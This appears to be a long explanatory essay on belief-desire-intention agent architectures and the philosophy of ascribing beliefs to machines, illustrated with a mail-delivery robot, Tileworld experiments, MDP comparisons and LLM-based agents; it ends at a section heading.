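In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded. In the trace, the intention to deliver the second parcel ended in cycle 9, when the program had no steps left to execute, although the robot had no belief about whether the parcel was in room 101. AgentSpeak(L) counts a goal as achieved when a plan for it reaches its end, whatever the plan has brought about. A programmer could add a last step that tests whether the parcel is in the right room, but neither the language nor the interpreter requires this.

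A proof about agents in a BDI logic may not hold for a program that is also called BDI. Wooldridge (2000) raises a more basic problem in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*. He calls a theory of agents "computationally grounded" if we can interpret it in terms of a concrete model of computation, and argues that we aren't entitled to say an ungrounded theory describes real systems.

Suppose an engineer wants to use a BDI logic to check that the mail robot never intends something it believes to be impossible. She can print out the database and the stacks after every cycle, but the logic uses possible worlds, so she first needs a rule that assigns worlds to these states. A stack containing p3 and p1 might mean that the robot intends to be in room 214, or only that it intends to recharge and then see which plan applies. The same program might pass her check under one rule and fail it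 under another.

In a footnote, Rao and Georgeff say that a stack efficiently captures the paths through the intention worlds, because the interpreter works out the possible sequences of actions only as needed. This is a reasonable way to think about stacks, but it doesn't give the engineer an exact rule.

Computer scientists can define a program's knowledge using a method called interpreted systems. Under this method, the robot knows whatever is true in every situation that it and its building could be in where its memory is the same as it is now. For example, if its sensor never fails, the battery is low in every situation where its memory contains `battery(low)`, so a robot with that entry in memory knows that the battery is low. This does tie the worlds to states of the program, but it also means that the robot knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including ones it could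 never work out.

Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, review the problems with this approach and argue for "syntactic" logics instead. In the simplest of these, an agent believes a sentence if its belief base contains that sentence. In cycle 5, the mail robot therefore believes that there is a parcel for room 214 and that there is one for room 101. It doesn't believe that there are at least two parcels in its tray, because it hasn't stored this and has no rule for deriving it. That is the right result for an engineer, since no plan could respond to the number of parcels. The drawback is that we can predict much less about what an agent believes with such a logic, because we can't assume that the agent has drawn even the obvious conclusions.

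Describing the program more exactly also narrows the gap. Rao designed AgentSpeak(L) partly for this purpose. Mark d'Inverno and Michael Luck went further in *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* (1998), which sets out a formal but computational model of the language and identifies some omissions in Rao's version. With an exact account of how each cycle changes the program's state, researchers could build model checkers for AgentSpeak programs. A model checker explores every course a program could take, within a model of its surroundings, and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. If the rule were "never unload a parcel in the wrong room", it would find the sequence of events that leads to the mistake in cycle 9, which weeks of testing might miss. It wouldn't show whether the engineer's model of the building was accurate.

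A third approach runs the logic directly, so there is no separate program to compare with it. Rao and Georgeff discuss one such language, Concurrent MetateM, and think its theorem proving is too slow when the surroundings change about as fast as the agent can calculate. Computers have become much faster since 1995, but people also expect software to respond faster, and the objection still applies to a robot in a busy corridor.

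### Agents built on language models

In many agents built on a language model, an ordinary program called a wrapper sends the model text containing instructions, a record of what has happened and a list of tools. The model replies with more text, which may include a tool call, such as a request to drive to the charger. The wrapper carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the longer text back. People often describe such an agent in BDI terms by calling its memory beliefs, its instructions desires, and its queued plans and tool calls intentions.

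Memory fits its label fairly well, because the model can use a note such as "charger free" in pursuing whatever it has been told to do. But if the notes include "10:00, charger free" and later "10:20, charger in use", both may stay in the record, and what the robot does depends on how the model interprets them together. In the AgentSpeak(L) robot, the sensors would have removed the first entry. If the record is long, the wrapper may send the model only the notes that seem relevant, and the rest have no effect on the next step. The model also has information from its training that isn't in any note, for instance that people shouldn't use lifts during a fire. Searching the notes therefore won't reveal everything that informs the robot's behaviour, though whether a trained network itself has beliefs is a further question.

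The robot's instructions include both commands, such as "Deliver all the mail by five", and information, such as "The charger is on the ground floor", sometimes in the same paragraph. A programmer who labels the whole paragraph "desires" simplifies the mapping by ignoring this difference.

The label "intention" is the least secure. In Jason, the next step comes from a stack, so a plan on the stack controls what the robot does until the plan ends, fails or loses its turn. A to-do list in a language model's record is just more text for the model to read, and the model may follow the list, rewrite it or request something that isn't on it. The list therefore persists like an intention only to the extent that the model tends to stick to such lists. If the wrapper works through the queue without calling the model again, the queue controls behaviour, but the robot may continue with a delivery after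 the reason for it has gone. A tool call that the wrapper is already executing is closer to an action than to an intention.

An engineer can test the mapping by changing one item at a time. While the robot is charging, she could delete "deliver to room 214" from the list and leave everything else alone. If the robot still sets off for room 214, something other than the list kept the delivery going. The model may have worked out the same plan again from the original instruction.

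The alternative is to keep an explicit BDI cycle and use the language model for particular jobs within it. The model could translate a colleague's remark to the robot, such as "This is for Maria, but she's out until two," into entries for the belief base, which the rest of the program would handle like any others. It could also choose between applicable plans when a fixed order is too crude, or write a new plan when none applies, as when the charger is occupied and p4 can't run.

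In such a hybrid, the delivery stays on its stack regardless of how the model words its next reply, and the engineer can see which belief made a plan applicable. The program can also reject a proposed plan that uses an action the robot doesn't have. The model can still make mistakes. If it translates "out until two" as "in until two", the robot will follow a sound plan at the wrong time, and nothing in the belief base will show the mistake. The model may also write a plan with a plausible trigger and sensible steps but omit a condition that an experienced programmer would have included.

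A BDI program can also use machine learning without a language model. Agiollo and Omicini's 2025 survey is about combining machine learning with BDI. For example, someone has to decide at what charge the mail robot's sensor reading becomes `battery(low)`. The robot could learn this threshold from its own trips by recording how much charge each delivery used. Its four plans would stay the same, but it would choose p3 on different occasions.

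The freer design can handle situations that no one wrote a plan for, an advantage that the labels don't capture. If the robot finds a notice on the door of room 214 reading "Back in ten minutes, leave parcels with Sam next door", the AgentSpeak(L) version has no plan that mentions notices, but a language model that can read the notice may take the parcel to Sam. To compare the two designs fairly, an engineer would have to give them the same language model, building and parcels, and count the parcels that each robot delivered to the wrong person or forgot. A robot that improvises well at the door may be worse at remembering, an hour later, that it still has a parcel for room 101.

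## What must a designer decide that the everyday words leave open?

The mail robot with four plans dropped a delivery if another robot was using the charger, because its programmer hadn't specified what to do when a plan fails. An onlooker who says the robot "intends to deliver the mail" expects it to wait or try again. But the word "intends" doesn't specify how long it should wait or what else it should try. Designers have to settle such questions one at a time, and they have settled them differently in programs with the same three data structures.

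### What the agent believes, and for how long

The word "believe" covers both firm and tentative beliefs, but a program needs a definite format for storing them. PRS and AgentSpeak(L) store beliefs as facts that are either in the database or not. The main alternative is to store a probability for each possible state of the world.

The format of a belief can change where the robot goes. Suppose charger A is four minutes away, but if it is occupied, the robot needs another ten minutes to reach charger B. Going straight to B takes nine minutes, and B is always free. A robot with the entry "A is free" drives to A. A robot that stores a probability *p* that A is free expects the trip via A to take 4 + 10(1 − *p*) minutes, so it drives to A only if *p* is above 0.5. If it saw A free twenty minutes ago and its confidence has since fallen to 0.4, it goes to B.

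A designer who prefers plain facts could delete the entry after twenty minutes, but she must then decide what a missing entry means. If it means that A is occupied, the robot will never go to look. If it means that the robot doesn't know, she can write a plan for finding out. *GROVE*, Leask's thesis on how agents should revise their intentions, describes a logic with a similar distinction for abilities, in which an agent may know that an action would achieve its goal, know that it wouldn't, or not have enough information to tell.

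The designer also has to decide what happens when a belief proves false. In an example from Bridewell, someone believes that a toaster is plugged in, follows the usual directions and is surprised when the bread comes out untoasted. The surprise may well make them check the plug. A robot that finds charger A occupied might delete only the false entry, or it might also treat every other entry of the same age as doubtful.

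### Goals to reach and goals to keep

"She wants to reach the library" and "she wants to stay healthy" use the same verb, but only the first goal has an end. Designers call the first kind an achievement goal and the second a maintenance goal. If an engineer stored "battery above 20%" as an achievement goal, the program would delete it as achieved the first time it found the charge above that level.

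A maintenance goal can prompt action either when its condition fails or when the agent predicts that it will. Suppose the robot must keep its charge at or above 20%, has 35% left, and receives a job that will use 20 percentage points. If it acts only once the condition fails, it will accept the job and drop below 20% on the way, whereas a robot that predicts the failure will recharge first.

The designer must also decide whether the program stores a goal as a condition to bring about or only as a procedure. Leask imagines a Mars rover whose wheels slip as it backs up to a collection bin to deposit rock samples. One rock falls into the bin by accident and another falls on the ground. The rover should drop its intention to deposit the first rock, which is already in the bin, and pick up the one on the ground. To do this, it must compare the condition "rock in bin" with what it sees. If it had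 stored only the procedure for tipping out its load, it would have no basis for treating the two rocks differently.

AgentSpeak(L) takes the procedural option, since a goal is complete when its plan ends. The agent language CAN combines both options by attaching a success condition and a failure condition to a goal's plan, so the program can stop early when either is met. This works only if the agent can check the conditions. For example, a mail robot with the goal "Maria has read the letter" may never detect that she has read it.

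### Which consideration wins

Someone who says "I wanted to go home, but I had promised to stay" reports a conflict and its outcome, but the words "wanted" and "promised" don't explain why the speaker kept the promise. CLARION resolves these conflicts with numbers such as drive strengths, while the BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues proposed in 2001, uses an order of priority.

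BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, each of which is a set of if-then rules. The agent starts with its observations, applies the highest-ranking rule whose "if" part holds, and adds the rule's conclusion to those observations. It repeats this, skipping any rule whose conclusion contradicts something it has already added.

Suppose the mail robot has a registered parcel in its tray and 40% of its charge left, with these rules:

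- Obligation: if there is a registered parcel, deliver it now.
- Desire: if the charge is below half, recharge now.
- Belief: if I deliver now, I don't recharge now, and if I recharge now, I don't deliver now.

If obligations outrank desires, the robot first concludes that it will deliver. The belief rule then adds that it won't recharge, which blocks its desire to recharge. If desires outrank obligations, the same rules send the robot to the charger. Broersen and colleagues call these two kinds of agent "social" and "selfish". In both, beliefs should outrank obligations and desires, because otherwise the robot could conclude that the charger was free just from wanting it to be.

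The position of intentions in the order also partly determines how stubborn the agent is. If intentions outrank desires, a new desire can't displace an existing intention.

Ranking whole categories is crude, because a social agent would let its battery run flat to meet a trivial obligation. A designer can rank individual rules instead, but she has many more rankings to get right. Assigning numbers makes trade-offs easier, provided she can say how many late letters are as bad as one flat battery.

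### What to do when a plan fails

A person who intends to enter a room and finds the door locked will usually look for a key, try another door or ask for help. Bridewell thinks we expect much the same of a robot, but a program does only what its failure rules specify. By default, Jason drops the whole stack, whereas JACK, another BDI language, can try any other plans that suit the situation before giving up on the goal.

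Trying other plans helps only if somebody has written a suitable one. In *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues point out that the most common BDI architectures don't do their own planning, and argue that this makes them cope badly with unforeseen events. They therefore translate the agent's mental states into a problem for a planning program called Graphplan, and translate its solution back. If the lift was broken, a mail robot built this way could work out that it should take the ramp to the first floor and another lift from there, even if nobody had written that route as a plan. But it would have to wait for the planner, which could combine only actions that the engineer had described.

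The right response also depends on why the plan failed. Leask's rover sets out to collect a rock and discovers that it is the tip of an enormous boulder. The rover should drop the intention, and perhaps the desire as well, because the obstacle is permanent. A mail robot should give up on a charger that technicians have removed, but wait for one that another robot is using.

### When to reconsider

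An agent may also need to change its mind when nothing has failed. "Intends" implies some resistance to doing so, but not how much. Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies specify the conditions under which an agent may drop an intention, but not how often it should check whether those conditions hold.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) investigated this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, using a simplified version of Tileworld. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had presented the original, a simulated grid, a year earlier in *Introducing the Tileworld*. In the simplified version, holes appear and disappear at random, and the agent scores points by reaching one before it disappears. The agent moves one square at a time in any direction and has to go round obstacles. It always knows where all the holes are without having to search, and it plans a route to one hole at a time. Planning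 takes time, and the world keeps changing while the agent plans.

A *bold* agent follows its plan to the end before it reconsiders, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long planning took. They measured an agent's effectiveness as the share of possible points that it scored.

All the agents became less effective as the world changed faster, because more holes vanished before an agent could reach them. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, since cautious ones kept making plans they didn't need. When it changed rapidly, cautious agents could do better because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or that a better one had appeared.

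According to Leask's summary, agents that immediately dropped impossible intentions beat blindly committed agents in most cases. Agents did best when they reconsidered in response to certain changes in the world, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a hole is eight steps away, a step takes one unit of time, and planning takes two. The table compares what happens if the hole stays and if it vanishes after five units:

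| Agent | Reaches the hole if it stays | Turns to another hole if it vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | After 10 units | After 10 units |
| Cautious | After 24 units | After 6 units |
| Reconsiders only if the hole vanishes | After 10 units | After 5 units |

The third agent does best because it learns about the hole without using any time or power to check. In a real building, a mail robot would have to use one or the other to find out whether the charger on another floor was still free. Tileworld shows that the right amount of reconsideration depends on how fast the world changes, but it overstates how well strategies that rely on noticing changes would work.

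Leask also describes later experiments by Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge, who varied how fast the world changed, how much of the grid the agent could see, and how reliably its actions worked. The rate of change affected the agent's effectiveness most. Schut and Wooldridge also built agents that estimated whether reconsidering was worthwhile. These agents reconsidered more often in rapidly changing worlds, so the designer didn't have to choose between bold and cautious in advance.

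### How long to think

An agent that estimates the value of deliberating must do so in less time than the deliberation would take. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should deliberate only when the expected improvement in its actions exceeds the loss from the delay, and that it should estimate this improvement from a probability distribution. Suppose that replanning its route takes the mail robot 30 seconds and has saved three minutes one time in ten. The expected saving is 18 seconds, so the robot should keep going. If a closed fire door raises the chance of a saving to one in two, the expected saving is 90 seconds and the robot should replan.

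The robot also needs a way to decide when to stop planning. Boella's *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents* combines a planner based on an "anytime" algorithm, which can return its best plan so far whenever it is interrupted, with a separate module that manages the agent's limited resources.

An intention can affect what an agent notices, so a designer must also decide how the agent directs its attention. Bridewell describes a driver who is changing the radio station and misses a clearly marked exit, even though her GPS is giving her directions. A programmer could have the mail robot check every sensor on every cycle, which would prevent such lapses but slow the robot down. Or each intention could specify which sensors to check. The robot would then react faster to whatever it was watching, but it might drive past a free charger without noticing it.

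### What is an intention in a policy?

A designer could avoid many of these decisions by working out in advance what the agent should do in every possible situation. The standard mathematical tool for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set *S* of states that the world can be in;
- a set *A* of actions;
- a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
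- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), the immediate reward to expect from action *a* in state *s*;
- a discount factor *β* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A solution to an MDP is a *policy*, which assigns an action to every state. One way to find the best policy is value iteration, which starts with a rough value for each state and repeatedly updates it:

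V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + β Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) V(*s′*) ]

When the values settle down, the best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum.

The method has trouble with large worlds. In Tileworld, a state consists of the agent's position and the set of squares that have holes, so a grid of *n* by *n* squares has *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. A three-by-three grid has 4,608 states, a five-by-five grid has about 839 million, and a twenty-by-twenty grid has about 10^123.

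Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, compared BDI agents with MDP agents on two grids too large to solve exactly, so the MDP agents used approximations. On the seven-by-seven grid, the best approximation considered only the three nearest holes but still beat the BDI agent, even when the BDI agent's planning took no time. On the twenty-by-twenty grid, the BDI agent was far ahead when holes appeared and disappeared slowly, and it never did worse than the MDP agents. At the fastest rates the results were close, because holes vanished before any agent could reach them.

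The result on the larger grid is partly due to how little the MDP agents could see. One of them used a policy pieced together from four small grids and saw only three squares in each direction, whereas the BDI agent saw the whole grid. Simari and Parsons call the work preliminary and their approximations somewhat crude. Programs such as AlphaGo, which learned to play Go at champion level, have since shown that an agent can choose good actions without listing every state, even when there are enormously many. The experiment therefore shows that a simple BDI agent can beat a badly approximated policy, but not that BDI is better for large problems in general.

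A policy has no entry for an intention, but *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) gives a way to find something that corresponds to one. It defines an intention as a state the agent has committed to reaching, and an "i-plan" as a sequence of actions for reaching it. The method is to follow the policy from the agent's current state, assuming that each action has its most likely result, until reaching a state whose value is a local maximum. That state is the intention, and the actions along the way are the i-plan. If a mail robot's policy is "go left" at each of three junctions and "dock" at the charger, its intention is to be at the charger.

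They can also go in the other direction. Given an i-plan with two actions, they assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the states along its path and 0 to all others, then run value iteration. The values spread outwards from the path with each round. After a few rounds, an agent that strays will head back to the path, and after more rounds it may find a better way to the goal.

Simari and Parsons prove that a BDI agent's i-plans agree with an optimal policy if the agent always picks the best intention and the best plan for it, and breaks ties in the same way. But a BDI agent normally chooses an intention before it plans how to achieve it, so it would have to know how good the intention is before knowing what achieving it would take. They think this is why BDI agents struggle to behave optimally.

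The correspondence leaves out part of what intentions do. Suppose two mail robots meet at a junction with the same charge and the same parcels. One turns left because it had decided to recharge, and the other turns right because it had decided to deliver. A policy has only one action for that state, so it can't describe both robots unless the designer makes the current intention part of the state. Simari and Parsons show how to turn a BDI agent's complete behaviour into a single policy by working out what the agent would choose if it deliberated in each state, as a cautious agent does. This would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly, so they offer it only as a theoretical result.

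### Two robots that fit one sentence

The onlooker said of the mail robot, "It went to the charger because it wanted power, believed the charger was free, and still intended to deliver the mail." Two robots can both fit this sentence but behave differently.

At 3:30 each robot has 30% charge and a parcel for room 214, which closes at 5:00. Driving uses one percentage point of charge per minute, and charging adds one. The charger is five minutes away. Room 214 is fifteen minutes from both the robots' current position and the charger.

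The *full-charge robot* gives recharging priority whenever its charge falls to 30%, and doesn't reconsider until the battery is full. The *top-up robot* reconsiders every minute and gives the delivery priority as soon as it has enough charge. It needs 40%, which covers 15 points to get to room 214, 15 to return to the charger and 10 in reserve.

Both robots drive to the charger, because the top-up robot can't deliver safely on a 30% charge. They arrive at 3:35 with 25%, and the onlooker's sentence is true of each of them. At 3:50 both have reached 40%. The top-up robot leaves and delivers the parcel at 4:05. The full-charge robot stays until 4:50 and gets to room 214 at 5:05, five minutes after the office closes.

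The robots differ in two decisions, and the table shows when each combination leaves the charger:

| | Recharging has priority until the battery is full | Delivery has priority from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **Reconsiders only when fully charged** | 4:50 | 4:50 |
| **Reconsiders every minute** | 4:50 | 3:50 |

An engineer who changed only one of the decisions would see no improvement. If the full-charge robot reconsidered every minute, it would reach the same conclusion each time. If it gave the delivery priority once its charge reached 40% but didn't reconsider, it wouldn't apply that priority until 4:50. An engineer who tested each change separately could easily conclude that neither decision mattered.

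The top-up robot isn't always better. It gets back to the charger at 4:20 with 10% charge. Suppose that at 4:50 someone has an urgent parcel for an annexe 35 minutes away, a round trip that requires 80% charge, including the same reserve. The full-charge robot can leave at once, but the top-up robot has to wait until 5:30.

### Do the everyday words help?

Although the everyday words leave much open, Emma Norling's experience of building models of people suggests a reason to start with them rather than with technical terms. In *BDI agents in social simulations*, Adam and Gaudou quote her argument that experts naturally describe their reasoning in terms close to those of BDI, which makes it easier to collect their knowledge, represent it and find errors in the model. Adam and Gaudou agree, but warn that BDI agents are complex and not always worth the trouble.

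Norling (2008), in *What Should the Agent Know?*, explains how she built models of expert players of Quake 2, a video game in which players search a maze of rooms for weapons and armour and try to kill one another. She watched three players compete, interviewed them about the phases of a game and their goals in each, and then asked about particular strategies, imaginary situations and memorable incidents. After each interview she looked for goals, plans and things the player had beliefs about, and based her next questions on what was missing. She modelled two of the players.

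One player told Norling that when he hears a lift start, he throws grenades into the shaft. He also said he sometimes starts the lift himself, runs round to the top and shoots whoever is throwing grenades into it. Norling got the outlines of two plans from this short passage and learned that the model must connect a certain sound with the location of a lift. She still had to ask whether the player assumes that someone will be waiting at the top and how he chooses between routes.

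The same everyday words could also mean different things to different people. Both players would leave a fight when their health was too low, but when Norling asked what "low" meant, one said he tried to stay above about 60%, while the other would run away at about 25%. Using one threshold for both would have made one of the models quite inaccurate.

The method also fails below a certain level of detail. Players talked about moving to a doorway or firing into a lift shaft, but the game accepts only key presses and mouse movements. Players make these fine adjustments without thinking and couldn't have described them reliably. Norling therefore extended the BDI model with a layer that turned the actions players described into game commands. She recommends other sources, such as data on human perception and performance, for knowledge that experts can't put into words.

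Her paper shows that the vocabulary works in interviews, but it doesn't measure how closely the models played like the people they represented, or compare these interviews with ones that used other terms. *Methodology for eliciting, encoding and simulating human decision making behaviour*, a thesis that also uses BDI, instead translates measurements of people's decisions directly into agents. This could catch cases where people misdescribe their own thresholds.

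Bridewell argues that terms such as "intention" have a meaning in BDI systems that is related to the everyday one but "not nearly as rich". For example, if we know that somebody plans to bake a cake, we can predict that she will take an interest in eggs. A BDI program with the same plan may pay no more attention to eggs than to anything else.

To show how much the everyday word covers, Bridewell lists nine functions and properties of intentions, and says that the list is incomplete. The mail robot with four AgentSpeak(L) plans has some of them:

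| What people expect of an intention | The mail robot |
|---|---|
| It stores the result of deliberation | Yes, as a chosen plan on a stack |
| It commits the agent to future action | Yes, until the plan ends or fails |
| It helps the agent coordinate with its future self | No, since one stack can drive the robot away while another is about to unload |
| The agent has the skill to carry it out | Only if the programmer's plans work |
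| The agent can report it | Only if someone adds a program that prints the stack |
| The report is clear and true | It would be accurate, but hard for a colleague to read |
| It has several levels, from plan to movement | Partly, since plans have subgoals but the movements are outside the language |
| It guides and monitors the action | Only where a plan includes a test |
| It can have triggering conditions | Yes, in every plan |

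Bridewell doesn't require every system to have all nine functions. AlphaGo had the skill to play and could report its current move, but on his informal analysis it chose each move in isolation and didn't commit to any later ones. It still beat human champions, which suggests it didn't need the other functions for that task. He asks researchers who say their system has intentions to name the functions they mean, connect them with the system's task, and explain why those functions are enough. He also recommends treating each working model as insufficient, asking what is missing, and adding that to the next one.

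Norling and Bridewell can both be right, because she uses the everyday words to ask people questions and he objects to using them to make claims about finished programs. An expert who says "I intend to get to the top of the lift first" gives the designer a goal and part of a plan. The expert probably also assumes that he would notice if the lift stopped halfway and would then do something else, but he is unlikely to say so unless asked. If the lift did stop, a program built from his words alone would still run to the top and wait.

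## Can an agent have beliefs and desires without parts that correspond to them?

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because opponents could expect to chase that program's queen around the board. But the program contained no rule or entry about bringing the queen out early. The behavior was a side effect of its ordinary rules for choosing moves.

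An engineer can point to the entry `charger(free)` in the AgentSpeak(L) robot and call it a belief, but she would find nothing comparable in the chess program. Whether the program had the belief anyway depends on what having a belief requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Predictable behaviour

Dennett calls anything an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance, and he requires nothing more. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981) discusses his usual example, a computer that plays chess. A player who sees that the computer's king is in danger predicts that the computer will do the rational thing and defend it. She could in principle get the same prediction from the program or the physics of the circuits, but she would never finish the calculation in time.

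Dennett supports his view with two imaginary robots that both behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary on different hardware. Sally runs quite a different program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, apart from details such as the length of her pauses. If we know that Mary wants coffee and thinks the café is open, we can predict that all three will walk to the café. Dennett concludes that we may ascribe to Sally any beliefs and desires we ascribe to Mary.

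On Dennett's account, a belief is a bit like a centre of gravity, which helps us predict when a chair will tip over even though nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. He allows that some systems may have a separate internal state for each belief, but thinks this is unlikely for people and animals. He also has a moral reason for not requiring such states. He thinks people can be responsible for their actions only if they have beliefs and desires. If a belief had to be a particular kind of brain state or program, scientists might discover that people who share a belief have no such state in common. This would seem to show that nobody has beliefs, and therefore that nobody is responsible for their actions. Dennett's account rules out that threat because it makes no claims about brain states or programs.

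Critics think this view also makes belief too easy to have. Ned Block imagined a machine that chooses each response by looking up its entire history in a table. It could behave just like a person, yet it seems wrong to say that it believes anything. One reply is that nobody could build it. A mail robot that reads 20 yes-or-no sensors 100 times could have 2^2000 different histories, or about 10^602, so any real robot that behaves sensibly must work out its responses from something much smaller than a complete table. Sensible behaviour is therefore good evidence of some useful internal organisation, but this doesn't answer Block's question about what we should say if the table did exist.

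A more practical difficulty is predicting people's mistakes. A clerk who forgets to carry the one adds 17 and 25 and writes 32. Using the intentional stance, we would predict 42, because a rational clerk would write that. To predict 32, we need to know how she adds. Stich thinks Dennett's idea would work better without its reliance on ideal rationality or its claim that beliefs are only useful fictions.

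In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Jago shows that ideal rationality fits ordinary reasoners badly. According to the intentional stance, a student who knows the rules of logic and wants to give true answers should get full marks in a logic exam. Dennett's answer is to start from perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require. Jago argues that the obvious ways of measuring how far to revise don't work.

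One measure of logical complexity, from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, counts the quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", that are nested inside one another. "Everybody has a friend" has two, because it means that for every person there is some person who is her friend. An agent with a competence of two would recognise all logical truths up to that depth but could be wrong about more complicated ones. However, it would believe every logical truth that contains only "and", "or" and "not", even one that fills a page. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can also handle far more complexity in that work than in other fields, so no single number describes her competence.

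Jago instead proposes bounds on the beliefs we ascribe to an agent. It believes at least what it explicitly judges to be true and at most what those judgements commit it to, and we shouldn't ascribe beliefs that its cognitive limits would prevent it from assenting to. This seems right, but to find those cognitive limits we have to learn something about how the agent reasons, so we are no longer relying on the intentional stance alone.

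### Does a thermostat believe that the room is too cold?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in 1979 that we can ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. It can have only three beliefs: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is all right. McCarthy thought an ascription was legitimate if it gave the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helped us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

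McCarthy agreed that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it. He included thermostats because a general theory is simpler if it covers the trivial cases. Mathematicians count zero and one as numbers for the same reason, although we would hardly need numbers if no collection had more than one member.

Ascribing beliefs to a machine is more useful when the machine is more complex. Suppose the heating in an office building depends on forty sensors and a holiday calendar, and the building is cold on a Monday morning. If the caretaker is told that the system thinks it is Sunday, he knows what to correct, even if he has never seen the wiring. With a simple thermostat, he would learn just as much from being told that a metal strip is stuck.

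In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) avoids arguing over the word "belief". Philosophers call states such as believing or wanting that something is so "propositional attitudes". Chalmers says a thermostat may have none in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. He calls such states *generalized* propositional attitudes, and they don't require the thermostat to have a mind. Sloman uses the suffix in "belief-like" and "desire-like" control states for much the same purpose.

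### Beliefs from a history of inputs and outputs

Jonker, Treur and de Vries (2002), in *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions*, offer a test that a program could apply, which neither Dennett nor McCarthy does. The test uses only an agent's past inputs and outputs. They assume that two copies of the agent with the same history of inputs will be in the same state, so a statement about the history can stand in for a statement about the agent's mind.

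By their criterion, an agent believes a fact if it has observed or heard about it and has received no contrary information since.

To qualify as an intention, a statement about the history has to be connected with an action and with an opportunity for that action:

intention and belief in the opportunity at *t*₁ → action at some *t*₂ ≥ *t*₁

action at *t*₂ → intention and belief in the opportunity at some *t*₁ ≤ *t*₂

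The first line requires the agent to act if it has the intention and believes it has the opportunity. The second requires every such action to follow from that combination. The conditions for a desire are similar. The agent must have the intention if it has the desire and believes it has an "additional reason", and every such intention must follow from that combination.

Jonker and colleagues illustrate this with an animal that sometimes sees food and sometimes has a screen in its way. The table shows four imaginary observations of the animal, and "food" without "screen" means the way is clear.

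| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | food, screen | no food | food, screen | food | food, **eats** | food, **eats** |
| 2 | no food | food | no food, screen | food | food | food, **eats** |
| 3 | no food | no food | food, screen | food | food | food |
| 4 | food | no food | food, screen | food, screen | food | food, **eats** |

All four rows fit the statement that the animal intends to eat when it sees food now and has seen food disappear before, with the absence of a screen as the opportunity. Seeing food is not enough, because in the third row the animal has food and a clear path from time 3 but never eats. In the other rows, it has already seen food disappear once.

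In the paper's example, the animal desires to eat when it sees that there is no food and has seen food before, so it desires what is no longer there. Taken strictly, this breaks the paper's own rule, because the additional reason is the presence of food, and the animal can't believe that food is present while seeing that it is absent. The example works if the desire, once formed, lasts until the food returns.

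A criterion like this can help an observer change what happens. In another of the paper's examples, an employee tries to get out of urgent tasks that nobody has warned him about. His manager can predict when he will want to avoid a task, and can prevent that desire by mentioning in advance that an urgent task may come up.

The criterion for belief is weaker than the other two because it doesn't require the information to have any effect. By this standard, a mail robot that saw a free charger an hour ago still believes that the charger is free, even if it has no memory and drives past. Jonker and colleagues describe their assumptions as deliberately simple and replaceable. They also show how to apply the criteria to an agent that does have internal states, where a database entry represents a belief if it is present exactly when the criterion for that belief holds. The entry `charger(free)`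 therefore qualifies if the sensors reliably add and remove it.

### Fodor's stored sentences

Jerry Fodor thought that an agent must have internal states that correspond to its beliefs and desires. On his theory, an agent believes something when it has a representation of it that plays the causal role of a belief, or is in the "belief box". This representation has parts, as a sentence has words.

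One argument for the parts is that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that Maria is following the robot can also think that the robot is following Maria. We would expect this if both thoughts contain the same components in a different arrangement. If each thought were a single state without components, it would be a coincidence that nobody has one ability without the other.

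Another argument for separate internal states is that they help explain which of an agent's desires caused an action. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) gives the example of Alice, who wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and believes that she can do both at the office. We assume that there is a fact about which desire made her go. She may have gone only to see her assistant, even though the e-mail would have been enough on another day. If her desires were just a summary of how she behaves, it would be hard to say what makes one of them the cause. This is easy if they are separate internal states, because one can be active while the other isn't.

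An apparent problem with stored rules is that someone inside the head would have to read them. In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) retell Fodor's story about this problem, in which a little man in your head takes down a book called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads the instructions one by one, and presses a button for each. We no longer need the little man once we explain each instruction by simpler abilities, and those by simpler ones again, until we reach processes that biology can describe. The Jason interpreter similarly follows the mail robot's plans without anyone reading them.

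A defender of Fodor can say that the chess program doesn't believe it should get its queen out early. The program represents the queen's square and the moves it is considering, and these representations cause its next move, but the rule about the queen is a pattern in the moves it makes. Dennett can reply that the designer's remark that the program has this belief was true and useful in the same way as remarks about people's beliefs. Both are right about the program, but they disagree about whether a useful pattern should be called a belief.

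### Could the everyday theory be false?

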